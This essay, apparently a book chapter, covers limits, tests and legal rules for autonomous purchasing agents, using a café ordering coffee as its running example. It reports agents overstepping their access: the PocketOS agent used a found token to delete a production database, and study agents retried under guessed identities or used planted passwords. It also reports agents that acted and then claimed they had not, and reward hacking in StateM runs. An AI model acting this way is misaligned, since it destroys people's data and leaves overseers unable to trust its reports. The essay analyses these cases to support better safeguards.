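Friday's learned rules rested on too few examples, and a short calculation shows how many a company needs. If an agent makes a mistake in a share *p* of its orders, the chance that it completes *n* orders in a row without one is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95% upper bound on the mistake rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have made such a clean record even less likely. For more than about 20 orders, the solution is close to

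*p* = 3 / *n*

After 20 orders without a mistake, the agent might still be getting one order in seven wrong. After 240, the upper bound on its mistake rate is 1.25%. An agent with a true mistake rate of 1.25% would still get through 240 orders without a mistake about one time in 20, so the bound is not a guarantee.

The company can compare this bound with the stopping rule's threshold, *R* / (*d* × *L*), where *R* is the cost of a referral, *d* the share of mistakes that the manager catches and *L* the loss. The number of clean orders that justifies no longer asking is therefore about

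*n* = 3 × *d* × *L* / *R*

The table uses the earlier figures of 4 euros per referral and a manager who catches 80% of mistakes.

| Possible mistake | Loss | Mistake rate must be below | Clean orders needed | Time at one order a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bags too many | 40 euros | 12.5% | 24 | Under 6 months |
| A duplicate order | 400 euros | 1.25% | 240 | 4.6 years |
| A useless order at the adjustable limit | 1,000 euros | 0.5% | 600 | 11.5 years |
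| 20 pallets instead of 20 bags | 16,000 euros | About 0.03% | 9,600 | 185 years |

The experience needed to trust an agent rises in proportion to the possible loss. An agent can earn more freedom over small orders within months, but no café will ever collect enough evidence to trust it with a 16,000-euro order. This is a strong argument for the two layers, because the company can set the agent's freedom over small actions based on experience but needs a fixed limit for large ones.

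An agent can be given more autonomy sooner if its mistakes are reversible. If the roaster takes back unopened bags for 40 euros, a duplicate order costs the company that amount instead of 400 euros, and the agent needs 24 clean orders instead of 240 before its limits are widened. Negotiating a right of return may therefore increase the agent's autonomy more than several years of clean orders would.

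This standard of proof is arguably too strict. If the manager reviews all 240 orders beforehand, the referrals cost 960 euros, which is more than the cost of two duplicate orders. A company could reasonably settle for 80% confidence, which takes about 130 orders. It could also let the agent place small orders alone and check them against the deliveries and invoices afterwards, which gives the same evidence without delaying the orders.

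Suppliers can collect evidence much faster by combining their customers' records. A hundred cafés that each place one order a week produce 9,600 orders in less than two years. But the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. If the roaster changes its order form, all 100 agents may make the same mistake on the same morning, and the supplier could not have foreseen this from the combined record.

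### When a clean record misleads

The calculation also assumes that the next order resembles the earlier ones. A record of 240 orders of 20 bags each is weak evidence about an order for 100 bags, so raising the limit from 1,000 to 2,000 euros would allow orders unlike any the agent has placed. The company should raise limits in small steps and keep separate counts for different roasters and products.

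An agent's past record also becomes a less reliable guide when a new model version replaces the old one. The new model may be better, as GPT-6 Astra was at avoiding duplicate orders, but the company can't assume that it is better at everything. Even with an unchanged model, an agent can behave differently over time. *StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites research on agents whose behaviour can change as software compresses and revises their memories.

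Undetected mistakes make the record look better than it is. If the company notices only half of the agent's mistakes, 240 apparently clean orders support a bound of 2.5% rather than 1.25%. The agent's own reports can't replace checking, as the unnoticed duplicates in Li's study showed. An order should count as clean only after somebody has compared it with the delivery and the invoice.

Referrals can also distort the record. Suppose the agent refers every unusual order to the manager, and she corrects a quarter of them before they go out. Nearly all the orders that reach the roaster are then correct, but partly because of her corrections. The company should score the agent's original proposals instead.

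Deliberate interference doesn't occur at a steady rate. A dishonest seller could fill 240 small orders perfectly, then cheat on the first large one after the company has raised the limit. The outer limit would still apply to that order.

### What "learning" can mean

The 2005 proposal lets limits widen as the agent learns, but several things can change while an agent is in use. Its model can change, usually because the supplier releases a new version. The software around the model can store corrections. The user can also come to trust the agent more even though the agent itself has stayed the same.

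*Beyond Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes MobiMem, a system for agents that operate phone apps, which stores corrections without retraining the model. The agent pauses when the user tells it to or does something on the screen that conflicts with its plan. It keeps the current screen, the unfinished plan and the list of past actions. The user corrects the agent in words or by operating the app directly. A model then compares the original plan with the correction, identifies where and why the agent went wrong, and saves an improved template for similar tasks.

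Stored templates raised the success rates of four models on 116 tasks in Android apps by between 10.5% and 50.3%, relative to the same models without templates. However, this result is for templates in general, not those that come from users' corrections.

A stored correction can also cause new mistakes. If the manager changes 20 bags to 30 in the week before Christmas, the agent needs to save "order more before Christmas", not "order 30 bags". MobiMem also stores past clicks and repeats them after checking that the button or field still has matching properties, such as its name and text. This check catches a redesigned page, but probably not a quantity box that looks the same and now counts pallets. A new template is therefore a reason to restart the count of clean orders for the tasks it affects, even though it is meant to improve the agent.

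In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, about 20% of sessions ran with automatic approval of every action among users with fewer than 50 sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, which doesn't necessarily mean they have given up supervision.

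That is plausible, but Anthropic also gives other possible reasons. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may just have eventually changed the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention. The sample covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before the study appeared, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These people may differ from new users in much more than experience.

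The study doesn't show whether the people who approved less suffered more mistakes, so a company can't use it to decide when wider limits are safe. Its findings may also transfer poorly to purchasing. A programmer can watch the agent work and test the code before releasing it. The typical turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and a café manager who isn't looking at the screen can't interrupt a purchase that quick. If she stops approving orders, the limits and triggers have to stop the mistakes that a programmer could stop by interrupting.

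### Narrowing limits again

Companies are likely to remember to widen a tight limit, because it causes daily annoyance, but they may overlook one that has become too generous, because it doesn't trigger referrals. They should therefore decide in advance when to narrow limits and have the program apply those rules automatically.

| Event | Change to the limits |
|---|---|
| Sign of interference | After the freeze, everything returns to the starting settings until someone has found the cause |
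| New model version or new tool | Everything returns to the starting settings until the agent has a new record |
| New roaster, product or unit of sale | The starting settings apply to those orders only |
| Confirmed mistake | The company recalculates the bound and narrows the limit if the bound is now too high |
| No orders of a certain kind for six months | The limit for that kind goes back one step |
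| Twelve months without renewal | The permission ends |

A single mistake in *n* orders raises the 95% upper bound on the error rate from 3 / *n* to about 4.7 / *n*. If the agent places a duplicate order after 240 clean ones, the bound rises from 1.25% to about 2%. The manager should then go back to reviewing such orders until the total reaches about 380 with no second mistake, which brings the bound back to about 1.25%.

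The company should also ask what else the same cause could affect. In 2011, the year before its large loss, Knight lost nearly 7.5 million dollars when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight changed that system and added a checklist item, but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send faulty orders. The SEC criticised it for preventing only an exact repeat.

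### Letting the agent tighten its own limits

An agent may discover a risk before anyone at the company does. StateM, a system built by Qin and colleagues, lets an agent add stricter checks during a long task if its *runbook* permits this. The runbook is a file that lists the stages of the work and the checks the agent must pass before moving on. The system records each addition, and the user can decide later whether to keep it. Qin and colleagues argue that weakening or deleting a user's check, or changing a permission, should require a decision by someone with special authority.

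For the café, this means the agent could start checking the unit of sale after seeing the word "pallet" on the roaster's website, but couldn't drop that check just because the check was delaying an order.

The restriction needs enforcement. StateM's runbook is an ordinary text file in the agent's workspace, and Qin and colleagues warn that such an editable file is not a security boundary. Whoever installs the system has to define which parts the agent may change. The café company should keep its limits in a separate program, under an account the agent can't use.

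Qin and colleagues tested whether StateM helps agents finish tasks, not whether it stops them from loosening their own checks. On a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 92.1% of runs with StateM, compared with a published 83.1% without it. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewers flagged nine of 445 runs for possible *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets credit for a task without doing it as intended. Qin and colleagues agreed that four of the nine shouldn't count. If a purchasing agent were rewarded in training for completed orders, removing a limit that got in the way would be a similar shortcut.

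It isn't always obvious whether a change tightens the rules. "Buy only from Northern Roasters" sounds stricter than a list of three approved roasters, but if Northern Roasters isn't on the list, it lets the agent buy from a new seller. A program can check for this by counting a change as a tightening only if the old rules already permitted every action that the new rules permit. Lowering a spending limit passes this test, but adding a seller doesn't, so the program refers that change to the manager.

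The test doesn't cover what a check does when it runs. In StateM, the commands attached to a runbook run with the permissions of the surrounding system, so a new "check" could delete a file or send a message. The café's agent should therefore choose extra checks, such as "compare the unit of sale" or "ask above this amount", from a list the supplier has prepared instead of writing its own code.

An agent can also tighten its own limits too much. If it added a check after every odd event, it would soon refer every order, and somebody who wanted to disrupt the company could provoke this. Checks that the agent adds should therefore expire after a few weeks unless the manager keeps them. When one expires, the limits return to what a person last approved, so the agent gains no new freedom. For each change, the program should record the old and new settings, the date, the reason and who approved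 it, since the company may later need to prove what it authorised.

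## Testing whether agents stop and ask

A long run of orders without problems is weak evidence that an agent will freeze when it should, because none of those orders required it to. The company has to create problems deliberately, preferably on a copy of the roaster's website that accepts orders but ships nothing.

### Four ways to cause trouble

Each test changes one thing about an ordinary purchase.

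| Method | What the tester does | Correct response | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inject a fault | Makes the website time out just after it accepts the order | Look up the order, and freeze if that doesn't settle it | Order again |
| Remove information | Leaves out which of two cafés needs the coffee | Ask before ordering | Pick the first address on file |
| Change the state midway | Switches the unit of sale to pallets after the agent has read the product page | Freeze before paying | Buy 20 pallets |
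| Plant a conflicting instruction | Adds a note to the product page with a new delivery address | Freeze and report possible interference | Send the coffee to a stranger |

Each test also needs a matching version without the problem, in which the agent should finish the purchase. Otherwise, an agent that always stops would get full marks.

The tester should write down the correct response before running the test. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) labels each injected fault by whether a retry can succeed. A retry can succeed after a brief time-out, but not after the service has suspended the account.

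Faults also need to be repeatable, or the supplier can't tell whether a fix worked. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, record an agent's run with its real tools, then run it again with one of 12 kinds of fault in a tool's response. Of the five agents they tested, the best passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. The agents usually failed by confidently using a wrong result, not by crashing. Once an agent departs from the recorded run, its later requests go to the live tools, so testing purchases without a dummy website could result in a real order.

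Some injected faults should produce no error message. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes tests that replace a correct result with a plausible wrong one. For the café, this could be a price list that loads normally but shows last year's prices.

The value of a clarification also depends on when the agent gets it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested this by giving four models missing information at controlled points in 84 tasks. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while details about inputs stayed useful until about halfway through.

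The tester should use the model and surrounding program that the company will use, because both can affect how often an agent asks. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model asked the user in 38.3% of runs under one program and 44.5% under another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7%. The agents were nearly as willing to act when a mistake could do widespread damage, so the tester should test those cases separately.

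### What to count

A tester needs at least three figures:

- *Missed stops*: the share of tests with trouble in which the agent carried on.
- *Needless stops*: the share of trouble-free twins in which it froze.
- *Harm before the stop*: what the agent had already spent, sent or deleted by the time it froze.

The third figure identifies agents that stop too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that cancelled a flight, then noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other and stopped, leaving the traveller without a flight.

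Combining the figures into one score can hide the fact that an agent acted before asking. For ambiguous tasks, *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) gives 40% of the marks to agents that change nothing before confirmation. An agent that paid first and asked afterwards could still earn the other 60%. The café company should count that as a failed test.

Task success is an even worse measure because it rewards guessing. Suppose 10 of 100 test orders don't specify which of two cafés needs the coffee, and nobody is available to answer questions. An agent that guesses gets about 95 orders right, so it scores higher than one that stops, which gets 90. But if each misdirected order costs 400 euros and each referral costs 4, the five wrong guesses cost 2,000 euros and the ten referrals cost 40. Having someone answer the agent's questions only partly fixes the problem, because a lucky guess still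 scores the same as asking.

A few tests are not enough to show that an agent reliably stops when it should. By the 3 / *n* bound used for clean orders, an agent that stops correctly in all 60 tests containing a problem might still miss up to 5% of necessary stops.

### Permission to stop and instructions to stop

A company can tell its agent that it may stop, or specify when it must stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) compared these two approaches on 12 models and 144 simulated tasks. The tasks involved tools such as bank accounts, email and smart locks, and the instructions for each task left out something important.

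The first version of the prompt offered no option to quit. The second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely, but not if it could still find that information safely. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

| Model | Tasks quit when permitted | Tasks quit when told when to | Safety change when permitted | Safety change when told when to | Helpfulness change when told when to |
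|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34% | 72% | +0.45 | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 58% | +0.38 | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 12% | −0.03 | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0% | +0.02 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Average of all 12 | 10% | 25% | +0.17 | +0.40 | −0.03 |

In one task, the user wanted to move all their Bitcoin to the address in a saved note, but the note contained two addresses. The agent that was only permitted to quit noticed the ambiguity but sent the money to the first address anyway. The agent with explicit instructions stopped and asked which address was right.

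Explicit instructions had little effect on some of the weaker models. GPT-5 rarely quit, but it started with a much higher safety score than the others (1.78, compared with 1.01 for Claude 4 Sonnet), so a low quit rate doesn't necessarily mean an agent is unsafe.

The average loss of 0.03 points of helpfulness seems small, but it doesn't measure how many fewer tasks the agents completed, which Bonagiri and colleagues didn't count. Claude 4 Sonnet's helpfulness barely changed even though it quit 72% of its tasks. On average, agents quit 25% of tasks when given explicit instructions about quitting, compared with 10% when only given permission to quit. Some of those tasks would have gone wrong anyway, so the number of good results lost is probably well below 25 in 100.

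All 144 tasks contained a trap, so the experiment also can't show how often the same instructions would stop an ordinary order. Qwen3-32B assigned the scores, simulated the tools, and was one of the models tested.

### Whether agents notice the problem

Instructions to stop help only if the agent notices that something is wrong. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this with 300 programming and database tasks. They created three to five gaps in each task by removing facts, making them ambiguous or adding contradictions. Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague supplied a missing fact only if the question was specific enough.

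The table gives the results for the database tasks, where a model passed if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with all the facts | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

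The same models passed 67% to 85% of the programming tasks when given all the facts, but only 1% to 9% when they had to ask for missing ones. The researchers chose gaps that an agent couldn't fill by guessing, so failing to ask does less harm in everyday work than these figures suggest, because a guess such as the first address on file is often right. Newer models did somewhat better. GPT-5.5 passed 29% of all the tasks, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.6.

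Trinh and colleagues combine the last two columns into a score called Ask-F1. If *r* is the share of gaps the agent asked about and *p* is the share of its questions that were relevant, then

Ask-F1 = 2 × *p* × *r* / (*p* + *r*)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has *r* = 80% and *p* = 8%, so it scores only 14.5%. An agent therefore can't score well by asking about everything. But the score weights missed gaps and wasted questions equally, and for a purchasing agent they are rarely equally bad. Fifty questions at 4 euros each cost 200 euros, half as much as one duplicate order. A company should therefore keep *r* and *p* separate and set its own costs for missed gaps and wasted questions.

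Training can improve this skill. The researchers rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for asking relevant questions and for the share of gaps it found. It became better at asking and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks.

AgentAbstain uses 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version in which the agent should act and another in which it should refuse or ask. The agent has to get both versions right, so always acting and always refusing both score zero. Across 17 models, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks in which they should act and 59.1% of those in which they should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs.

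When the trouble emerged during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had already returned the warning sign to the agent. This is encouraging for a supplier, because a conventional program can check the same responses. If the product page now contains the word "pallet", the program can freeze the agent whether or not the model responds to it.

In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed that it hadn't. This is another reason to rely on the action log instead of the agent's own report.

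### Judging an action and taking it

Asking an agent what it would do takes much less work than building a dummy website, but it gives misleading answers. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) had ten models judge proposed actions in short scenarios, then gave them 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model chose to ask the user less often when carrying out tasks than when judging actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

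Written rules worked far better than general judgement. When a policy specified which actions needed approval, three models decided correctly 97% to 100% of the time, and their few errors were unnecessary questions. For the café, "refer any order whose unit of sale isn't a bag" is therefore a better instruction than "ask if something seems odd", although a rule like this covers only problems somebody has foreseen.

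Three students also labelled the scenarios, and comparing the model's choices with the majority label gives an estimate of both kinds of error. Claude Opus 4.8 would have acted in 40% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 21% of the cases where most would have acted. Suppose the restaurant group's agents had the same error rates and took 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them mistaken. They would miss four of the mistakes and stop 207 correct actions, and reviewing those correct actions alone would take nearly seven hours a day. These figures are probably too high, because real orders are mostly easier to judge than these scenarios and the students often disagreed. But a test in which half the cases are problems always understates the burden of needless stops in practice.

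None of these experiments put real money or customers' data at risk, and none involved a manager who might take days to answer. They are useful for comparing two agents or two sets of instructions, but they are poor predictors of a company's losses.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, an agent deleted a company's live database without stopping to ask. The company, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was the programming tool Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, and that it deleted the database with a single request to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

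Crane's post is dated 25 April and puts the deletion on the previous afternoon. LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue!* quotes it at length, and *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* adds how the agent got access. Together they give this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details didn't match what the system expected.
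3. It found an access token, a kind of digital key. PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed deletions.
4. It used the token to delete a storage volume, apparently to clear the mismatch. The volume also held production data.
5. Railway's system deleted the volume and the backups stored with it, without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds.

Reports conflict on how much data PocketOS lost. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported that months of customer data were gone, and PocketOS began helping its customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Later that week, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway had restored the data, "apparently in full". The OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and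 Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss", but a model wrote that summary. The loss was almost certainly temporary, but it disrupted the rental firms.

The same OECD summary mentions a 30-hour outage and the deletion of all backups. In the post, Crane promises a "30-hour timeline", which isn't necessarily the length of the outage, and refers only to volume-level backups. Railway evidently still had some way to restore the data.

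TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* criticises PocketOS for using the agent on live systems, whereas Crane describes a task in staging. These accounts can both be true, because the task was set in staging but the token also gave access to the live system.

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. In response, Railway recovered the data, published a blog post about new safeguards, and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. Cursor has given no comparable explanation to compare with Crane's account of what the agent did.

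#### The "confession"

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and should have asked first. Many headlines presented this reply as a confession.

The reply is not evidence of the cause. A language model generates such an explanation from the conversation, and asking what went wrong makes an admission of fault more likely. These statements can be unreliable, as some agents in AgentAbstain acted and then claimed to have refused. The reply is still useful as a list of things to check. For example, the log should show whether the agent looked up the volume before deleting it.

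#### What would have stopped it

The agent's first opportunity to stop and ask was the credential mismatch. This was a permanent refusal, so the agent should have frozen and referred the problem to someone at PocketOS instead of looking for another key. The program that runs the agent can enforce this by allowing only the credentials issued for the task. This is difficult with a coding agent because it can often send requests from a command line that the program doesn't control.

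It is not unusual for agents to look for another way in when they are denied permission. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes a task in which the agent lacked permission to delete an audit log. In 127 of 288 trials, it tried again under a guessed identity such as "admin" or "root". Across the study's main trials with restricted agents, a tool's response revealed a planted administrator password 106 times, and the agent used it in 24 of those cases. All 24 involved two small models, so the rate may not apply to a model like Claude Opus 4.6. The databases correctly refused the agent's own identity but accepted the stolen password because it was valid.

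The most reliable place for the stop is Railway's own system, because every deletion has to go through it, whichever token the agent has found. When Railway receives a request to delete a volume that holds production data, it could hold the request until a person approves it through a separate channel. Requiring someone to type "DELETE" to confirm, a step Crane complained was missing, wouldn't ensure that a person had approved, because an agent can type it too. A 48-hour delay is cruder, but Railway wouldn't have to recognise that the request came from an agent, and there would be time to refer the request to a person before the data is gone.

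### Incidents without a total

A different limit would have helped in an incident five months later. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. If the agent deleted them one by one, a limit of 100 deletions without approval would have stopped it after about a fifth of a second. The same limit would not have protected PocketOS, where a single request did all the damage.

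Incidents like these prove that a failure is possible and help designers find the missing check. They can't show how common the failure is, because people rarely write about an agent that ran into a credential problem and asked the user. Large losses also get more coverage than small ones, and the first reports can be wrong about the damage, as they were for PocketOS.

Studies that start from a known number of sessions avoid part of this problem. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. In one session, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent's changes destroyed existing user data. The agent then proposed another change that would have deleted the data store again. A rule to freeze after any unexpected data loss would have prevented that second proposal, but not the original loss.

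The café company can get a total for its own agent by logging every order, every freeze and every mistake that somebody discovers later. A log of freezes alone would leave out the times the agent should have stopped but didn't.

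## Mistaken contracts the user cannot disown

Suppose none of the café company's checks or limits catches the change from bags to pallets. At two in the morning, the agent enters "20" on the roaster's website, which accepts the order automatically. When the manager arrives at eight, the company has a contract for 20 pallets of coffee at 16,000 euros, and she wants to know whether the company has to pay.

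Subirana and Bain hoped that freeze-and-refer would help with mistakes like this, which the user may be unable to disown. *Legal programming* distinguishes three cases: the other party knew of the mistake, should have suspected it, or saw nothing unreasonable. A user can sometimes escape the contract if the other party knew, but hardly ever if the order looked normal.

### What a signature proves

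The agent may have signed the order digitally with a private key, which is a secret number that only its holder should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed the order and that nobody has changed it since.

The signature check fails if a stranger changes the delivery address after the agent signs, but it passes if the stranger changes the address in the agent's settings beforehand, because the agent then puts a valid signature on the wrong address.

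Even with a valid signature, a court would have to decide whose act the order was and whether it binds that person. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) separates these questions in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. The model law uses attribution only to identify the person behind a system's output, and leaves the consequences to other rules, such as the law of mistake.

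The café can rarely escape the contract by arguing that the order was the agent's act and not its own. The café chose the agent, set its limits and benefits from its purchases, so the order is almost certainly the café's act. To escape the contract, the café needs a rule that releases it from its own act.

### What the roaster knew

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) sets out when one party's mistake can undo a contract. If that party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party actually knew this, the contract is *void*, meaning it never existed. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. If the other party didn't know but a reasonable person would have, the contract is *voidable*, meaning the mistaken party can have it set aside, but only if the other party also behaved unconscionably.

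| What the roaster knew | Example | Likely result in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| It knew of the mistake | A clerk remembers that the café always buys 20 bags, and accepts the order without asking | No contract |
| It should have suspected a mistake | Nobody looked, but the order is 40 times the café's usual quantity | The contract stands unless the roaster also behaved unconscionably |
| It saw nothing unreasonable | The café is a new customer, and the roaster sells pallets every day | The contract stands |

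The result in the middle row varies between countries. The Singapore judges noted that English authorities, on balance, seem to reject any such relief.

The mistake must also concern a term of the contract, such as the price or quantity. The judges cite an English case in which an employee settled a claim after mistaking the date on which a ship had finished unloading. The other side noticed and kept quiet, but the settlement stood because the date wasn't one of its terms.

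This rules out many of the mistakes a purchasing agent is likely to make. If the agent misreads the stock count and buys 20 bags that the cafés don't need, the company must pay for them, even if the roaster's driver saw a full storeroom the day before. The company has a better case over the pallets, because that mistake is about quantity, which is a term of the contract.

The café can still lose, because only what the roaster knew before the contract was formed counts. If the website accepted the order at two in the morning, a clerk who notices the mistake at eight is too late. The clerk's knowledge does count if the website's terms say that an order is only an offer until a person confirms it.

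### Two programs and a price 250 times too high

The Singapore case tested these rules on contracts made by software on both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed about 98% of the market-making orders on it, which keep a market supplied with buyers and sellers. It placed them through a program that took its prices from other exchanges. B2C2, a trading firm, traded on the exchange using its own software, which ran with little human involvement.

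1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its pricing program. The program lost its market data and stopped placing orders to trade the currency ether for bitcoin. It sent no error message, because the setting for such messages was off.
2. Over the next six days, the existing orders ran out. The exchange's software then wrongly concluded that two traders who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It began buying ether for them at the best available price.
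3. B2C2's software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. When it had too few, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who wrote most of the software, had included this price so that the program could keep running without market data.
4. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, they were worth about 12.

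Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under the exchange's terms, a filled order was irreversible. Quoine replied that a warning on its website allowed it to cancel trades at "aberrant" prices, but it hadn't given users enough notice to make the warning part of the contract. Quoine's main defence was that the two traders had bought by mistake.

#### Why the trades stood

Four of the five judges rejected that defence. Nobody at either firm knew about the trades while they were happening, so the majority had to decide whose knowledge to examine. Both sides had used *deterministic* software, which always gives the same output for the same input. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place.

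They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he intended to exploit this. They accepted that he had mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had thought trades at that price unlikely and hadn't considered in detail how they might happen.

The majority also held that the traders' mistake didn't concern a term of the contract. The programs had produced the price exactly as designed. The law of mistake gave the traders no relief for wrongly assuming that the exchange would work properly, or that protective systems would freeze trading if it didn't.

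The roaster could use the same argument against the café, claiming that the agent entered "20" as designed and that the café was wrong only about how its own software would handle a new form. The café would answer that it was mistaken about the quantity itself. That seems the better view, but the Singapore decision makes it less certain than if the manager had typed the order.

At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave the email little weight because he wrote it after the trades. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, who wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", considered it the key evidence. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances, and he believed Boonen's email showed the answer.

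Mance's test would make it easier for users to escape absurd contracts made when no one is monitoring the software. The majority's approach gives the other party more certainty, but it can also leave a company better off if nobody monitors its software. Even under Mance's test, the café would have a weaker claim than the traders, because a large café chain might want 20 pallets, but nobody wants to pay 250 times the market price.

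The majority's rule also fits a language model poorly, because a model can respond to the same page in different ways and the people who trained it had never thought about this roaster or its pallets. UNCITRAL considered a rule for judging a party's state of mind when an automated system acts, but left the question to judges.

#### What a freeze would have changed

Quoine's pricing program did half of what Subirana and Bain proposed. It stopped placing orders when it lost its data, but it did not alert anyone. A referral on 13 April would have given Quoine's staff six days to fix the passwords.

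The exchange's software could also have frozen just before the trades. One trader, Pulsar, held about 13.5 bitcoin, and the software sold about 3,000 on its behalf. Checking the account balance, or comparing the price with the previous day's, would have stopped that sale.

B2C2's fallback price let the program continue when it had nothing on which to base a price. A freeze would have prevented the trades at 10 bitcoin. But B2C2 profited from those trades, so it had little reason to want a freeze. A user shouldn't rely on the other party's software to stop a contract that favours the other party.

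A freeze on B2C2's side could have helped the traders in another way. If the software had asked Boonen at midnight whether to sell at 250 times the market price, and he had agreed, he would have known something was wrong before the contracts existed. The traders would have had better evidence of his knowledge, but they would still have needed to show a mistake about a term.

Once the trades had gone through, Quoine no longer had the right to cancel them, so its cancellation breached the contract. The majority pointed out that the parties could have bargained for a right to review or confirm trades but hadn't.

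### The American rules on errors

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute for American states. Nearly all of them have adopted it, with New York, which has its own law, the best-known exception. Three of its sections matter most for the café's order:

- *Section 9* covers attribution. An electronic record or signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and anyone can prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure works.
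- *Section 14* allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did.
- *Section 10* covers changes and errors.

Sections 9 and 14 make the pallet order hard to disown, so an American café would turn to section 10.

The closest these laws come to rewarding freeze-and-refer is a rule in Section 10. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, the parties can agree on a security procedure to detect changes or errors. If one party follows it and the other doesn't, the party that followed it can avoid the effect of a mistaken record if the other would have detected the error by following the procedure. Nevada has the same rule, and so do the Illinois General Assembly's *Effect of change or error* and the Massachusetts General Court's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record*.

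Suppose the café and the roaster agree that both systems will hold an order for a person to confirm if its total is more than double the previous order's.

| Who carried out the agreed check | Who can avoid the pallet order under this rule |
|---|---|
| The café but not the roaster | The café, if the roaster's check would have caught the mistake |
| The roaster but not the café | The roaster, if the café's check would have caught it |
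| Both | Neither |
| Neither | Neither |

Both parties must have agreed to use the procedure. The café gains nothing under this rule by running a freeze-and-refer procedure only on its own computers, however good it is. Writing the procedure into its supply contract could change that, but it would also let the roaster out of a mistaken order whenever the café skipped its own check.

A referral could probably form part of such a procedure, because the Act's definition of a security procedure includes callbacks and other acknowledgements. It is less clear whether the pallets count as an error under section 10, which applies to errors in a transmission between the parties. The roaster could argue that the order arrived exactly as the agent sent it. But under the Act's official comment, a buyer who types 1,000 instead of 100 has also made an error, which helps the café.

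#### A rule for humans who deal with agents

Section 10 also protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error*, the person can avoid the result if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The person must notify the other side promptly after discovering the error. The Act also requires that the person take reasonable steps to return whatever they received and that they have not benefited from it.

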